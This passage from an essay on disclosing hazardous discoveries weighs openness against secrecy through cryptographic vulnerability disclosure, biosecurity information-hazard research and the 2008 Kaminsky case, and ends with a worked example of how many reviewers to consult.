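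Security researchers commonly attach a deadline to such arrangements. Google's Project Zero normally gives a company 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it, which keeps the company from burying the problem. A government "first look" with no time limit would lack this protection, and the NSA could have reasons to keep a weakness open, since it breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones. Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew of these weaknesses, a question only people with access to classified information can answer.

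New standards already exist that fix the weaknesses the companies found, but switching to them takes years instead of weeks. That is a good argument for publishing the warning at once and keeping the methods secret during the migration, but not for keeping them secret forever. Other cryptographers will eventually need the methods to check that the new standards don't share some subtler version of the problem.

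### Openness and its limits

The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz defended a strong presumption against secrecy in *The Weapon of Openness* (1989). He argued that science and technology advance by trial and error, and that people can't correct errors they aren't allowed to see. Bad secret projects survive because they escape criticism, and officials can cite security to hide waste or corruption. He thought openness gave democracies an advantage because they can tolerate criticism more easily than dictatorships can.

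Biosecurity researchers have been more willing to restrict information. In *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (2019), Gregory Lewis and colleagues argue that existing safeguards were designed mainly to control dangerous materials and handle dangerous knowledge badly. They recommend that researchers look for hazards before starting a project, ask how much the results would help both well-meaning and malicious people, and then disclose them in the way that most favors the well-meaning. In one of their cases, a 2001 experiment in Australia, scientists trying to make mice infertile produced a virus that killed even vaccinated mice. By the time the scientists understood what they had made, they could only decide whether to publish.

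James Smith and Jonas Sandbrink developed this approach in *Biosecurity in an Age of Open Science* (2022). Journals can no longer reliably stop a dangerous paper, because authors often post it online before any editor sees it. Smith and Sandbrink therefore want review to begin when researchers plan the work. For a small, especially dangerous class of research, they suggest storing data and code where approved users can work with them, instead of letting anyone download them.

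Another case from Lewis and colleagues supports both camps. In 2013, scientists in California reported what they believed was a new type of botulinum toxin that no available antitoxin could stop, and withheld its genetic sequence. Government researchers later found that an existing antitoxin worked. Withholding the sequence was sensible given what the discoverers believed, but it made it harder for other scientists to find the mistake, which is the kind of error Kantrowitz worried about.

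The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Kantrowitz was mainly concerned with how institutions behave over decades, and Lewis and colleagues with individual findings. A secret finding can still be published later, but publication can't be reversed, which favors waiting when the danger is extreme and nobody has a defense. The advantage of waiting shrinks as more people become able to make the discovery themselves. Openness is the better rule for most research. Exceptions should be narrow, have an end date, and be reviewed by someone who gains nothing from the secrecy.

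### Getting a second opinion

A finder usually can't tell alone whether a hazard is real. If the finder tells no one, errors may go uncorrected, but asking everyone would reveal the hazard. Consulting a few reviewers provides most of the benefit. Suppose each reviewer has an independent 20 percent chance of misjudging a hazard and a 2 percent chance of leaking it, and the finder follows the majority.

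| Reviewers | Chance of a wrong verdict | Chance of a leak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 2% |
| 3 | 10% | 6% |
| 5 | 6% | 10% |

Going from one reviewer to three reduces the risk of error more than it raises the risk of a leak. Going from three to five changes both risks by about the same amount, so whether it is worthwhile depends on whether an error or a leak would be worse. Three independent reviewers are better than five colleagues, because people who share a teacher or an employer may make the same mistake.

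The finder can begin by describing only the finding's general type and how bad it would be if true, then asking whether the reviewer is willing to hear more. People who already work in the field are the safest choice, since they learn the least that is new. Many software companies have a private address for reports of flaws, and many universities have a biosafety committee. If neither exists, a specialist with no stake in the result is better than a public forum. A finder who is afraid of losing credit can publish a digital fingerprint of the document. Like the sealed envelope in Paris, this short code reveals nothing practical about the contents but later proves that the document existed.

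Reviewers can also vouch for a danger without describing it. In 2008, some experts publicly doubted that Kaminsky had found anything new until he explained the flaw to them privately. They then told everyone else to install the patch. But one of these experts worked for the firm that later posted the details by mistake. Soghoian wants something similar for the weaknesses found in 2026, with the government briefing independent cryptographers and letting them tell the public how much to worry. People are more likely to believe them than the NSA.

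Getting a second opinion is riskier when the information harms whoever learns it, because the reviewer is exposed to it too. This risk is often avoidable because the harm depends on the reader. A geneticist can read a stranger's Huntington's result without distress, and someone who has already seen a play loses nothing by hearing its ending.
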